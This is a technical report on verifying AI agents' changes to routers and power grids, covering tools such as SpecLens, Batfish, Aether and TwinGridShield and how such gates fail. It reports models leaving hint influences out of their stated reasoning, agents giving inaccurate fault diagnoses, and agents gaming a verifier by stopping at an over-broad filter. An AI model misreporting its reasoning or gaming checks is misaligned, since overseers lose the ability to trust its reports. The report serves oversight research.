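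Before fine-tuning, 887 of the 1,000 templates were wrong, and all 887 would have passed a format check. Of the templates with faulty constraints, more than 90% lacked a constraint that was in the request, and a similar share included one that wasn't. The model often seems to have replaced the requested constraint with a different one.

Demirel and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the model on 90,000 examples, made up of 30,000 templates with three wordings of the request for each. Of the 20 templates still wrong afterwards, half had the wrong scope, an error a reviewer could easily miss.

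The 98 percent figure is probably too optimistic for a control room, because synthetic requests follow patterns that a model can learn, and engineers phrase their requests less regularly. In the November article, a newer model with 9 billion parameters produced valid templates for all of another 1,000 synthetic requests, but only 92.0 percent had the right meaning, so 80 valid templates did not match the request.

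Larger models make the same kind of mistake less often. Machado and colleagues gave 100 slice requests to eight model configurations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both turned every request into a policy, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the right type of slice for 99 requests and GPT-5 for 96. The types are ordinary broadband, very fast and reliable links, and connections for large numbers of simple devices. A wrong choice could put a critical service on a slice designed for video.

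A person can catch such errors by comparing the template with their request before anything else runs. Each constraint has seven fields, so this takes less work than reviewing the resulting settings.

### From a setting back to the requirement

Software can calculate much of the backward trace for routers. *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecLens, a system that starts from a configuration that has passed verification, an automatic test against stated requirements. For each line or field, SpecLens computes a subspecification, the condition that element must meet for a network-wide requirement to keep holding while everything else stays the same.

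Write *C* for the configuration, φ for the requirement, *h* for one place in the configuration and *g* for a new value there. The ideal subspecification ψ(*h*) accepts *g* exactly when the changed configuration still meets the requirement:

*g* satisfies ψ(*h*) ⇔ *C*[*h* ← *g*] satisfies φ

Software would have to reanalyse the whole network for every setting to compute this exactly. SpecLens solves an easier problem by finding which values leave the current routes unchanged.

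1. **Simulate the stable routes.** Routers tell their neighbours which destinations they can reach, and each router picks its best route to each destination. After a while the choices stop changing. SpecLens uses a simulator called Batfish to calculate where they settle.

2. **Fix those routes.** For each router, SpecLens records the best routes its neighbours have, the route it chose and the labels attached to that route. Given the same routes from its neighbours, the router must make the same choice again. If every router does so, the whole network keeps its routes, so SpecLens can examine one router at a time.

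3. **Free one field.** SpecLens replaces the value in that field with an unknown, *v*, and leaves the rest of the configuration alone.

4. **Solve for the unknown.** A constraint solver simplifies the resulting formula until only the condition on *v* remains. If any value would preserve the routes, the condition is empty.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a router must be able to reach the addresses beginning with 10.1. One line of its filter accepts every address beginning with 10. When SpecLens lets the address in that line vary, the resulting condition is that the first number must stay 10. The next line rejects addresses beginning with 192.168. Its condition is empty because no value there could affect the route.

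A reviewer can skip the configuration lines and fields whose conditions are empty, which saves a lot of reading. The configuration of Internet2, a real network of 10 routers, has 89,586 lines and fields. For a given destination, only 1.8 percent of them, or about 1,600, had a non-empty condition. SpecLens took about 10 minutes to compute the conditions.

### A filter that blocks too much

Suppose a company must not advertise any private routes within 10.0.0.0/16 to the outside world. The "/16" fixes the first 16 bits, so the block contains the 65,536 addresses that begin with 10.0. The block 10.0.0.0/8 fixes only the first 8 bits, so it contains every address that begins with 10, 256 times as many.

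Engineers enforce the rule with a prefix list, which picks out the routes that the router will then block. Zhang and colleagues compare two versions:

```
permit 10.0.0.0/16 ge 16
permit 10.0.0.0/8  ge 8
```

In this list, "permit" means a route matches, and "ge" sets the smallest prefix length that counts as a match. Both versions pass verification because both stop the private routes from leaving. The second also stops legitimate routes to addresses that begin with 10.1, 10.2 and so on.

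SpecLens computes this condition for a line with prefix *p* and minimum length *l*:

10.0.0.0/16 ⊆ Addr(*p*) and *l* ≤ 16

The prefix must cover all of 10.0.0.0/16, and the minimum length must be 16 or less. The reviewer can now see that the requirement is for a /16 and that the line contains a /8.

She still has to notice the difference herself, because the wider line also meets the condition, as would a line that blocked every route. The condition doesn't require 10.1 to stay visible from outside. If someone had written that down as a second requirement, the wider line would have failed verification. Without it, an agent that revises its configuration until the verifier accepts it could easily stop at the wider line.

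### How 23 people used subspecifications

Zhang and colleagues tested SpecLens with 15 professional network operators, with between 1.5 and 11 years of experience, and 8 graduate students in networking. Each participant did one easy and one hard maintenance task with subspecifications, and one of each without them. This within-subject design reduces the effect of differences in skill between people. Each task offered three possible edits, and participants had to select those that kept the stated requirement intact. They could use any other tools.

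With subspecifications, accuracy was on average 52 percent higher in relative terms, such as a rise from 1.5 to about 2.3 points out of 3, and completion time was 23 percent lower. The table gives each task's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if subspecifications had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

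| Task | Lines of configuration | Accuracy, p-value | Time, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Update that must keep traffic on several equal paths | 117 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 2. Clean-up that must keep private addresses blocked | 117 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 3. Clean-up that must keep a destination reachable | 289 | 0.0068 | 0.17 |
| 4. Update that must not carry traffic between outside networks | 289 | 0.0046 | 0.0289 |

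Accuracy improved significantly only on the two hard tasks, and time only on the last task, which participants finished 1.5 times as fast. The 23 participants were split between two conditions, so each comparison has only about a dozen people per side. After a standard correction for running four tests per measure, both accuracy results would still be significant, but the time result would not. Subspecifications probably helped people judge edits to long configurations, but the evidence that they saved time is much weaker.

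The operators' accuracy rose by 39 percent and the students' by 164 percent. The operators gained less mainly because they did better without help. They saved no time on the easy tasks. With subspecifications, they spent 1.4 times as long reviewing as the students did, and several said they wanted to understand a configuration fully before making a critical change.

The tasks also suited the tool, because participants had to decide whether an edit preserved a stated requirement, which is what a subspecification determines. Some participants judged edits from the conditions alone, without reading the full configuration. That worked in the study, but it would lead a reviewer to approve the filter that blocks too much.

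Seven participants used AI assistants, mostly to clarify syntax. In one case especially relevant to reviewing an agent's work, a professional operator asked an assistant to interpret a line of a route map, a list of rules for accepting and altering routes. The assistant correctly explained what the line did but left out an effect further downstream, and the operator approved an unsafe update. Assistants sometimes answered incorrectly without subspecifications and correctly when participants supplied them, but only two participants used an assistant in the tasks that included subspecifications.

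SpecLens scored 62 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on which the usual benchmark is 68, but 16 of the 23 participants said they would like to use it frequently. Nine of the 15 operators expected to need technical support, compared with three of the eight students, so a company that adopts such a tool should train its staff well before an outage.

### Where subspecifications stop

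SpecLens computes conditions that preserve the current routes, but the rerouting plan changes a route on purpose. The new next hop for group 4 would therefore violate conditions computed for the old configuration. The engineer has to verify the proposed configuration first and then compute conditions for that version. She could then see, for example, which lines keep hospital traffic on its path through B.

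SpecLens gives false alarms even when no change of route is intended. Its conditions are sound, so any single edit that meets them preserves the requirement, provided the verifier's model of the network is accurate. But they are not complete, because an edit can violate a condition without breaking the requirement. For example, a new filter on a router may drop its main route to a destination, causing the router to switch to a backup. The destination is still reachable, but the changed route violates the condition. Blocking every violation would reject some safe plans, so it is better to run the full verification again when a violation occurs.

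Edits that are safe one at a time can also fail together. In a simplified version of Zhang and colleagues' example, two lines of a prefix list both accept addresses that begin with 10.1. An engineer can change either line freely because the other still accepts those addresses, so the condition on each line is empty. If she changes both, the router may no longer accept them. SpecLens warns people who edit several places on the same router and computes a joint condition, which here requires at least one line to keep accepting the addresses. Agents often change several lines at once, so their plans need the joint condition.

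SpecLens covers only the routes the network settles into. Routers don't all switch at once, and packets can loop or get lost during the change, so an edit can meet every condition and still interrupt calls for a few seconds. SpecLens also doesn't calculate performance. It would have accepted the agent's first rerouting plan, which put 88 Gb/s on C–B, provided that the routes met the stated requirements. The current version leaves out firewall rules and some of the methods large operators use to steer traffic.

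### Why the model's own explanation is not a trace

Asking the agent why it changed a setting would be much easier than tracing the change, and the answer would probably be clear and might well be right, but it would also be generated text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model explains itself by the same process that produces its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. According to *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), an agent's plan or its stated reason for using a tool may be a plausible justification after the fact, with no effect on the outcome.

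*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often models leave out something that influenced them. Young added misleading hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. Earlier work that Young cites found acknowledgment rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

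A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, which are what users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), an analysis of the same experiment, found that the reasoning and the final answer diverged in 55.4 percent of 10,506 cases, with rates for individual models between 19.6 and 94.7 percent.

These percentages come from exam questions with planted hints, which are very different from router configurations, so they don't carry over to a control room. But the same kind of omission could easily occur there. An agent might choose the path through C because an old ticket in its context described C as the usual detour, and then explain its choice only in terms of link loads. An engineer who read the explanation would check the loads and never learn about the ticket, which might be years out of date.

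Some systems present a decision together with its explanation, which makes the two easy to confuse. In *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026), one call to a language model decides which intents to admit, assigns control programs to them and gives a rationale for each intent. Software can record the assignment, but not the rationale, as a fact, because only the assignment determines which program runs next.

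Demirel and colleagues list "explainability drift" among their system's failure modes, in which the stated reasons stop matching the numbers. They require each reason to cite figures, and they log each one and check it against the policy. In the example of the 7 Mbps threshold, software can compare the cited average of 6.92 with the measurements. The rationale's other claim, that a lower threshold would stabilise retransmissions, is much harder to check. The design limits the damage from a bad reason because the language model chooses only the direction of a change and ordinary code calculates its size.

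Power grid agents can apply a similar rule to numbers. Rojas and colleagues require a system to trace every figure it reports to the output of a trusted tool, and to report a failure instead of quietly repairing the answer. This stops an LLM from inventing a voltage, but the voltage can still be wrong because a solver can run without error on an outdated model of the grid, as in the case Badmus and Pandey describe.

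A trace therefore has to record both what influenced an action and what supports it, a distinction that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. The old ticket influenced the choice of C but doesn't justify it, while a load calculation could justify the choice even if the agent never read it. An engineer needs the record of influences to find out what went wrong, and the record of support to decide whether to approve the action. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain, and few systems that report protecting their records against tampering.

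The approval screen can still include the model's explanation, as long as it labels the explanation as the model's and shows the logged evidence next to each claim. If a claim has no evidence, the engineer has to check it herself or send the plan back.

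## Checking a plan by machine before a person reads it

Software can settle many questions about a plan before an engineer opens it, which leaves her more time for the rest. It makes sense to run the quickest checks first, so that a plan with a missing field can go back to the agent within a second instead of occupying a simulator for several minutes.

### Four checks, from quickest to slowest

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
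|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | A missing field, a word where a number belongs, a router that doesn't exist | A well-formed command that does harm |
| Permissions | An action the operator has not allowed this agent to take | An allowed action with a bad value |
| Network-wide properties | Traffic that can't arrive, traffic that arrives where it shouldn't, loops | Overload, delay, trouble while routers switch over |
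| Simulation on a digital twin | Overloaded links or power lines, missed service targets | Anything the model or its data leave out |

Cui and colleagues require the first two checks before a plan reaches the operator. Neither check predicts what a command will do to the network, so an agent that is allowed to edit the routing policy on router A could still edit it badly.

The other two checks predict a plan's consequences. A verifier calculates where traffic can go, and a simulator also accounts for how much traffic there is and predicts how well the network will carry it. The agent's first rerouting plan would fail only in the simulation, because it overloaded C–B but still left all the traffic a route to its destination.

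### How Batfish checks a configuration

Batfish, the open-source verifier that SpecLens uses to simulate routes, reads configuration files and calculates how the network would treat traffic, without accessing any router. Suppose that several clinics connect through router A, a hospital's servers through router B, and a guest Wi-Fi network through router C. The operator requires that the clinics can reach the servers (a reachability requirement) and that the guests cannot (an isolation requirement).

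An engineer asks an agent to shut the guests out, and the agent adds one line to the filter on router B:

```
  Router B, traffic towards the hospital
    1  permit  anyone
+   2  deny    guests (10.4.0.0/16)
```

The new line looks right, and it passes the schema and permission checks. Batfish then works in four stages:

1. **Parsing.** It translates each router's file into a common model, so that equipment from different manufacturers can appear in the same calculation.

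2. **Routing simulation.** It calculates the routes on which the routers settle. Here A and C both send hospital traffic to B.

3. **Verification.** It follows the traffic through the routes and filters. There are far too many possible packets to try one by one, so Batfish groups packets that the network treats alike and follows each group as a whole. All the guests' packets reach B and match line 1, which permits them. A router applies the first rule that matches and ignores the rest, so line 2 never takes effect.

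4. **Explanation.** It returns a counterexample, such as a packet from 10.4.0.9 that travels from C to B and enters the hospital's network under line 1.

The agent swaps the two lines, and both requirements now hold. An engineer could have found this mistake with a single test packet. But if the filter had let in only a few guest addresses, a test packet would probably have missed them, while the verifier checks every address.

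*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the 2015 paper that introduced Batfish, reports that the tool found many violations in two large campus networks and that the operators confirmed most of them as configuration errors. Later versions analyse networks of thousands of devices within minutes, according to *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023). These versions represent sets of packets with binary decision diagrams, which store each set compactly as a series of yes-or-no questions about a packet's bits.

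Each Batfish run checks only one state of the network. If the link between C and B fails, the guests' traffic may go through A instead, where different filters apply. The engineer can test this case by removing the link from the model and running Batfish again, but she has to think of doing so.

### What verification does for an agent's repairs

A good verifier can justify a gate, but Bilal and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that an LLM agent has used the gate successfully. Two ETH Zurich studies provide some evidence on that.

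Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, introduce Cornetto, a set of 231 faulty networks for language models to repair. They start from maps of real networks with 20 to 754 routers and generate a working configuration for each. Batfish calculates where traffic goes, and a second program turns the result into requirements of four kinds:

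- Reachability: traffic from a router can reach a destination.
- Isolation: traffic from a router cannot reach a destination.
- Waypointing: traffic to a destination always passes through a given router.
- Load balancing: traffic to a destination spreads over a given number of paths.

The software then inserts one to eight faults from a library of 27 types. One type is the reverse of the guest example, a rule at the top of a filter that blocks traffic before later rules can permit it. On average, the faults change 0.44 percent of the configuration lines but alter 6.8 percent of the network's properties, and about half of the properties in the worst case.

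Each model receives the map, the faulty files and the list of broken requirements. It has to diagnose the problem and propose edits in one answer, without a chance to test them. Protogeros and colleagues then count the requirements that the repair restores (*F*), leaves broken (*U*) and newly breaks (*R*):

fix score = *F* / (*F* + *U* + *R*)

regression rate = *R* / (*F* + *U* + *R*)

If a fault breaks 100 requirements and a repair restores 60 of them but breaks 20 others, the fix score is 60/120, or 50 percent, and the regression rate is 20/120, or about 17 percent. A repair counts as fully successful only if it restores every broken requirement without breaking any others.

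| Model | Fully successful | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.3% | 44.2% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 55.4% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9% | 33.9% | 12.8% |

GPT-5.2, the best of the nine models tested, fully repaired only one network in four. Newer models probably do better, but the differences between the columns are likely to last longer than the scores. Gemini 3 Flash restored more than Claude 4.5 Opus but did about three times as much new damage, so an operator who chose a model by its fix score alone could pick a more dangerous one. When a network had several faults, the models tended to stop after finding only some of them.

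Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, gave GPT-5 mini, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B tools for the same 231 networks. Their agent can list the routers, open one configuration at a time, edit a working copy, run the Cornetto verifier and undo its edits. After 30 steps, the software submits whatever the agent has produced.

Asadli and colleagues report that agents scored higher than single answers by an average of 12 percent in repair and 17 percent in safety, apparently in percentage points. These averages seem to measure the benefit of opening files on demand and editing in several steps, not the benefit of the verifier, because the researchers switched the verifier off until the final scoring in the only comparison that covers all four models.

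They tested the verifier's own effect on two models:

| Setting | GPT-5 mini, fix score | GPT-5 mini, regression rate | Qwen3.5-9B, fix score | Qwen3.5-9B, regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Agent with verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Agent with verifier, all information supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% | 14.8% | 8.3% |

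Access to the verifier cut new damage by about 70 percent for GPT-5 mini and by about half for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5 mini also repaired less with the verifier, a drop of 4.4 points that may be partly chance. Asadli and colleagues suspect that the feedback made it more cautious. GPT-5 mini also scored 1.9 points lower with 30 steps than with 20, which they attribute to randomness and to changes in how it used its tools.

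GPT-5 mini cost 1.8 cents per network for a single answer, 9.1 cents as an agent without the verifier and 4.9 cents as an agent with it. The verifier's reports are shorter than the configuration files that the agent kept opening without it.

Even with the verifier, GPT-5 mini left well over half of the broken requirements unrepaired. Agents ran the verifier only two or three times per network and spent most of their steps reading files. Some also submitted repairs that broke something new, although they could have found the damage with the verifier, which used the same requirements as the final score. A verifier that can't block a submission therefore isn't enough. A gate that ran the same test on the final version and rejected any new violation would have stopped all of those repairs.

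The agents' repairs were better than those in the single answers, but their written diagnoses were often worse. The diagnoses included about as many of the real faults but listed more faults that didn't exist. An engineer reviewing such a repair should rely on the verifier's report before the agent's account of what was wrong.

### Aether: agents that choose the tests

Batfish doesn't calculate traffic loads, and an operator may need several other tools to cover what it leaves out. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Cisco and Swisscom in which agents choose and combine such tools on a digital twin, which stores the network as a graph of devices, settings and connections. The agents can use Batfish to check reachability, loops and filters; two programs that estimate delay and packet loss; and one that looks for unusual configuration lines.

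Five agents, all running on GPT-4o, divide the work. An assistant talks to the engineer and passes tasks on, and a query agent looks up facts in the graph. The other three take a change through these steps:

1. The impact agent reads the request and lists the devices and services it may affect.

2. The test planner writes tests for this particular change. If the change should withdraw a route, for example, one test is that the route has disappeared.

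3. An engineer or separate software writes the new configuration. Aether only tests it.

4. The test executor creates a copy of the network with the change in it, runs the tests and reports the results.

5. A person decides whether to deploy the change.

Each result belongs to a numbered snapshot of the network. If someone else changes the live network in the meantime, Aether repeats the tests for the parts that conflict.

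Auge and colleagues tested Aether on eight invented changes, such as taking a router out of service or rewriting a filter. Each had a sound version and a faulty one, and the researchers repeated the runs with different wordings. Any gate can be judged by its unsafe-approval rate, the share of unsafe actions it lets through, and its false-rejection rate, the share of safe actions it blocks. Aether detected 94 percent of the faulty changes, so its unsafe-approval rate was 6 percent. Its precision was 64 percent, so about a third of the changes it blocked were sound. Since there were equal numbers of sound and faulty changes, its false-rejection rate must have been a little over half.

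Many of the false alarms came from tests that needed data the twin didn't have. When Auge and colleagues counted only the test aimed at the main fault, precision rose to 89 percent. The misses were concentrated in one scenario, where taking a router out of service would have pushed traffic onto a broken backup path. Aether caught that fault in only 60 percent of runs. Missing a broken backup path is especially serious because nobody notices the fault until the main path is gone.

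They also replayed two past incidents from a large internet provider on a laboratory network of 25 routers. In the first, two parts of the network passed routes back and forth until traffic looped. In the second, routers split traffic over two paths, one of which could not deliver it, so half the flows were lost. A simple connection test would have passed half the time. Aether blocked the faulty change in every run of both incidents, taking between six and seven minutes per run. The "100%" error detection in the paper's abstract refers to these two incidents. Precision was 57 percent for the first and 90 percent for the second.

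Even here, the planner sometimes left out an important test. It omitted the end-to-end connection test in 25 percent of runs on the first incident, and the test for whether certain routes had disappeared in 11 percent of runs on the second. Other tests caught the faults anyway, but an operator shouldn't rely on that. The operator can avoid the problem by setting a list of tests that run on every change and letting the agents add to it.

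The tools also don't support every network feature. Auge and colleagues had to extend Batfish to handle IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, and several routing features that the provider used. A verifier may pass a plan for a network whose features it models wrongly or not at all, so engineers need to know which features it supports before they trust the result.

### Sandboxes and release rules for power grids

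Researchers have also built agents around the power-flow solvers that grid operators already use. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for voltages outside their limits, overloaded lines and disconnected parts of the grid, and tries to correct them. A planner agent can open or close switches, place batteries and reduce customers' load. An executor agent checks that the solver can process each action, then applies it to a sandbox, a separate copy of the grid model. A validator agent reruns the analysis to check that the old violations are gone and no new ones have appeared. If the plan did not improve the results, the software restores the copy and the planner tries again.

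Zhang and colleagues tested six language models as the planner, on grids of up to 69 connection points with as many as 29 violations at once. Four models solved every scenario. The two smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, solved 63 and 44 percent of them. The validator could report failures back to the weaker models, but it couldn't supply a better plan.

Two features of the design would cause trouble on a real grid. The published algorithm recalculates violations after each action, but only to determine whether it can stop early. A plan could therefore pass even if its first step overloads a line and its second relieves it. That is harmless in a sandbox, but on a live grid the overloaded line might disconnect before the second step. The validator also checks only for violations, so it would accept a plan that cuts customers' supply even when operating a switch could have solved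 the problem. The planner's instructions rank cutting supply last, but no check enforces the ranking. The workflow also has no step for a person to approve the result.

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, puts the check between the agent and the grid's controls. The agent has no credentials of its own, and a command goes through only if it satisfies the release rule:

*G*(*x*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is well formed and *f*(*x*, *a*) is in *S*; otherwise *G*(*x*, *a*) = 0

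Here *x* is the present state of the grid, *a* is the proposed action, and *f*(*x*, *a*) is the state the digital twin predicts after the action. *S* is the set of safe states. In a safe state, the grid is connected as a single network, every line and generator is within its limits, and the load that operators have cut stays within a total limit and a stricter limit for critical customers. If *G* is 1, the gate releases the command. If *G* is 0, the gate blocks the command and sends a list of the violated limits to an operator or a separately certified controller.

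Rafy proves that no released command can lead to a state outside *S*, under three assumptions: every command passes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the twin predicts the relevant quantities exactly. The result follows almost directly from these assumptions, and the third never holds perfectly in practice.

The test used a standard model grid with 14 connection points and 20 lines. No language model took part. A random source proposed the commands, and Rafy set it to pick an unsafe one 84 percent of the time to imitate an agent under attack. In 500 trials it produced 421 unsafe commands:

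| Check | Unsafe commands released, out of 421 |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Schema only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The schema check caught nothing because every command was well formed by design. The zero in the last row was guaranteed unless the code had a bug, because Rafy used the same grid model, data, line limits and rules to decide which commands were unsafe and which to release. Rafy therefore presents the result as a test that the software follows its own rule.

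A second experiment is more informative because Rafy let the real grid differ from the gate's model. When the load at each point differed from its measured value by up to 20 percent, the gate released 5.63 percent of the unsafe commands. When the lines could carry 20 percent less than the model assumed, it released 30.09 percent. The second rate is higher because the model's line limits were all too high, whereas errors in the loads partly cancel out.

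An operator could protect against this by setting the gate's limits below the official ones, but the gate would then block some safe commands. The prototype also leaves out voltages, so it could approve a command that causes one of the voltage violations Grid-Agent looks for. And it checks one command at a time, so it wouldn't detect a harmful sequence whose steps each look safe.

### The requirement nobody wrote down

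All of these checks need a list of requirements to compare the plan with. Cornetto extracts the requirements from a working network, 12,700 on average, so nobody has to type them. But the list describes what the network does, including things nobody intended.

Another method is to learn requirements from mistakes. In *MeshAgent*, Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) study agents that write short programs to analyse or change a graph of a network. When asked to add a switch to a data centre, GPT-4o placed it beside the chassis that should have contained it and omitted its port's capacity. Zhou and colleagues turn such failures into invariants, conditions that every correct answer must meet. One invariant is that a chassis contains switches, a switch contains ports, and every port has a capacity.

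MeshAgent uses each invariant both as an instruction in the model's prompt and as a test of the program the model writes. If the test fails, the model tries again. If its answers keep failing or contradict one another, the system withholds the answer and a person helps update the invariants. With 14 invariants, MeshAgent correctly answered 91 percent of 240 benchmark questions, and 98 percent of those it answered at all. Without them, the figures were 74 and 85 percent.

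That is a large gain from a short list, but the tasks involve programs that work on graphs, and none involves installing a configuration on a router. Learning an invariant from failures also requires something to go wrong first, which is harmless in a sandbox but could mean an outage on a live network.

The revised rerouting plan moves 20 Gb/s for group 4 from the direct link A–B to the path through C. Neither method would help if router C were across the national border and group 4 included a health insurer whose contract keeps its data inside the country.

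The plan passes every check, even though it would break the contract as soon as it ran. It is well formed, and the agent may edit the routing policy on router A. The insurer's traffic still arrives and still passes through B, because the new path runs from A to C and then to B. The simulated loads all stay below the company's limit. Even checking the plan against a complete list of Cornetto's four kinds of requirement, taken from the network before the change, would not reveal the problem, since none of them can express that traffic must stay away from a router.

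The contract is in a filing cabinet in the legal department, so better software would not have found this. An engineer could find it if she asked which customers are in group 4, where the new path physically goes and why their traffic took the old one. She has time for such questions because she doesn't need to recalculate the link loads. After rejecting the plan, she can add a rule that the insurer's traffic must not pass through C, and the verifier can enforce it from then on.

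## When the check relies on the same data as the agent

No check covered the insurer's contract because nobody had written it down as a requirement. A plan can also break a written requirement and still pass if the check uses wrong data. Suppose the reading for link C–B is an hour old and shows 58 Gb/s, but the load has since risen to 75. The agent proposes to add 20 and calculates a new load of 78. The simulator uses the same database, so it also calculates 78 and passes the plan because the limit is 80. When the change runs, the link carries 95 Gb/s, which is 15 over the limit.

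The agent and the simulator agree only because both started from 58, so running the simulator again would not have helped. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, calls this a shared-evidence failure, in which a gate approves an unsafe action because the data or records it shares with the agent are wrong. It is a form of common-cause failure, the safety engineering term for one fault that makes several safeguards fail at once. Rafy's gate released no unsafe commands when its model of the grid was right, but it released 30 percent of them when its line limits were 20 percent too high.

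### Wrong inputs in a live network

*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied every major outage over five years in one large cloud provider's wide-area network, which connects sites across long distances. Wrong input to the central controller was the most common root cause and accounted for more than a third of the outages. In one case, faulty software built the network map before all the routers had reported, so the map was missing about a third of the real capacity. The controller calculated the best possible paths for that map, and the real network became congested. The operators' automatic checks on the map only confirmed that no region was empty.

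CrossCheck compares the controller's inputs with signals taken directly from the routers. Every link provides two counts that should match, the bytes sent at one end and the bytes received at the other. CrossCheck can tell a faulty counter from a wrong traffic input because a faulty counter causes disagreement only among the readings around it, while a wrong input disagrees with the counters along whole paths.

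Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck beside the live network for four weeks, without letting it intervene. It caught the one wrong input known to have occurred and raised no false alarms. A single catch is weak evidence about how much it would miss. The lack of false alarms is more informative, because the controller makes new decisions every few minutes and even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would overwhelm the operators. In the rerouting example, the counters on routers C and B would have shown 75.

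### How grid operators estimate what they cannot measure

Grid operators don't have a meter at every point, so they use state estimation, in which software combines the available readings with a model of the network to calculate the most likely voltages and flows everywhere. EPRI's *State Estimation* (2018), from a US electricity research institute, describes a popular method called weighted least squares. The software looks for the state of the grid, *x*, that makes this sum as small as possible:

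Σ ((*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*)) / *σ*ᵢ)²

Here *z*ᵢ is the reading from meter *i*, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the reading it should give if the grid were in state *x*, and *σ*ᵢ is the meter's typical error, so more accurate meters get more weight.

The leftover mismatch can reveal a bad reading. If 100 amps flow into a junction and the meters on its two outgoing lines show 60 and 55, at least one of the three meters is wrong. With a meter on only one outgoing line, the software would assume the other line carries the rest and would find no mismatch. Operators therefore need more measurements than unknowns to detect bad data. High-voltage transmission grids usually have enough, but local feeders have few spare measurements, and the software fills the gaps with estimates of demand. EPRI adds that detecting measurement errors and network model errors at the same time is typically impossible.

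A mismatch also doesn't show what is wrong. *August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how this delayed MISO, the region's grid reliability coordinator, on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout. A line in southern Ohio had disconnected at 14:02, but MISO's model still had it in service, and the state estimator could not find a solution. At 15:09 an engineer suspected that line, but an operator mistakenly told him it was working. He kept trying to get a solution with the wrong line status for about 20 minutes, until the operator phoned the neighbouring coordinator and learned that the line was out. Once they corrected the model, the estimator worked.

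### A test with a hidden true grid

Xia tested gates on the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard model of a local grid with 123 connection points, after adding 26 solar power systems. Solar output raises the voltage nearby, so the operator caps how much each system may export. Each of the 1,654 test requests is for a group of two to five systems to export more. The voltage must stay within 5 percent of its nominal value everywhere, so a 120-volt supply may not exceed 126 volts.

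The simulation uses two separate models. One represents the true grid, and the other is the operator's digital twin, which relies on network records, a few sensors, demand forecasts and the solar power systems' own reports. The gates have no access to the true grid model, but a hidden scorer runs each request on it to determine whether the request was safe. Rafy's main test used the same model as both the true grid and the twin, so it couldn't reveal failures caused by the agent and the check relying on the same data.

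Xia placed every request close to the limit. On a 120-volt supply, the highest voltage would be between 124.8 and 125.9 volts after a safe request, and between 126.1 and 127.8 volts after an unsafe one. This makes the test demanding, and its error rates don't describe everyday requests.

The ordinary gate estimates the state of the grid, tests the readings for bad data, and uses the twin to predict the voltages after the change. With correct data, it approved 3 percent of unsafe requests and rejected 3 percent of safe ones.

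### One inequality per meter

The independent gate requires everything the ordinary gate does and adds readings from smart meters, which reach the operator through a separate channel. For each meter it selects, the following must hold:

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ limit

The twin still predicts the rise, but a measured voltage replaces the estimated one. In this invented example, the estimate is 123.6 volts both times and the twin predicts a rise of 1.5:

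| | Estimate + rise | Ordinary gate | Meter reading | Meter + rise | Independent gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate roughly right | 125.1 V | Approves | 123.8 V | 125.3 V | Approves |
| Estimate too low | 125.1 V | Approves | 124.9 V | 126.4 V | Rejects |

The gate reads four meters at the points where the twin predicts the largest rise, and all four readings must pass. If any fails, the gate sends the request and the failed check to an operator. Another stage can first apply a quarter or half of the requested change and compare the rise at the meters with the prediction.

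Xia then falsified the data that the solar systems report, in a way that the tests for bad data seldom notice. The table shows how each gate performed:

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, falsified data | Safe requests rejected, correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate, limit lowered by 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate, limit lowered by 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Second reading from the falsified source | 94% | 3% |
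| Independent meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| The inequality at four independent meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| The inequality and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

A stricter limit improved safety only by blocking most of the safe requests. Comparing the meter readings with the estimate was also a much weaker check than the inequality, although both use the same readings. It raises an alarm only if the gap is large relative to the meter's error, but a smaller gap can be enough to push a request over the limit.

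Xia also tried feeding the extra readings into the state estimator, which engineers might prefer. With both methods tuned to the same target rate of false rejections, the estimator let through 32 percent of unsafe requests and the inequality let through 8 percent. The estimator blended the four readings with the falsified ones, which moved its answer only about a sixth of the way back towards the truth. Giving the solar systems' reports much less weight closed most of the gap, but to do this an operator must know in advance which source to distrust.

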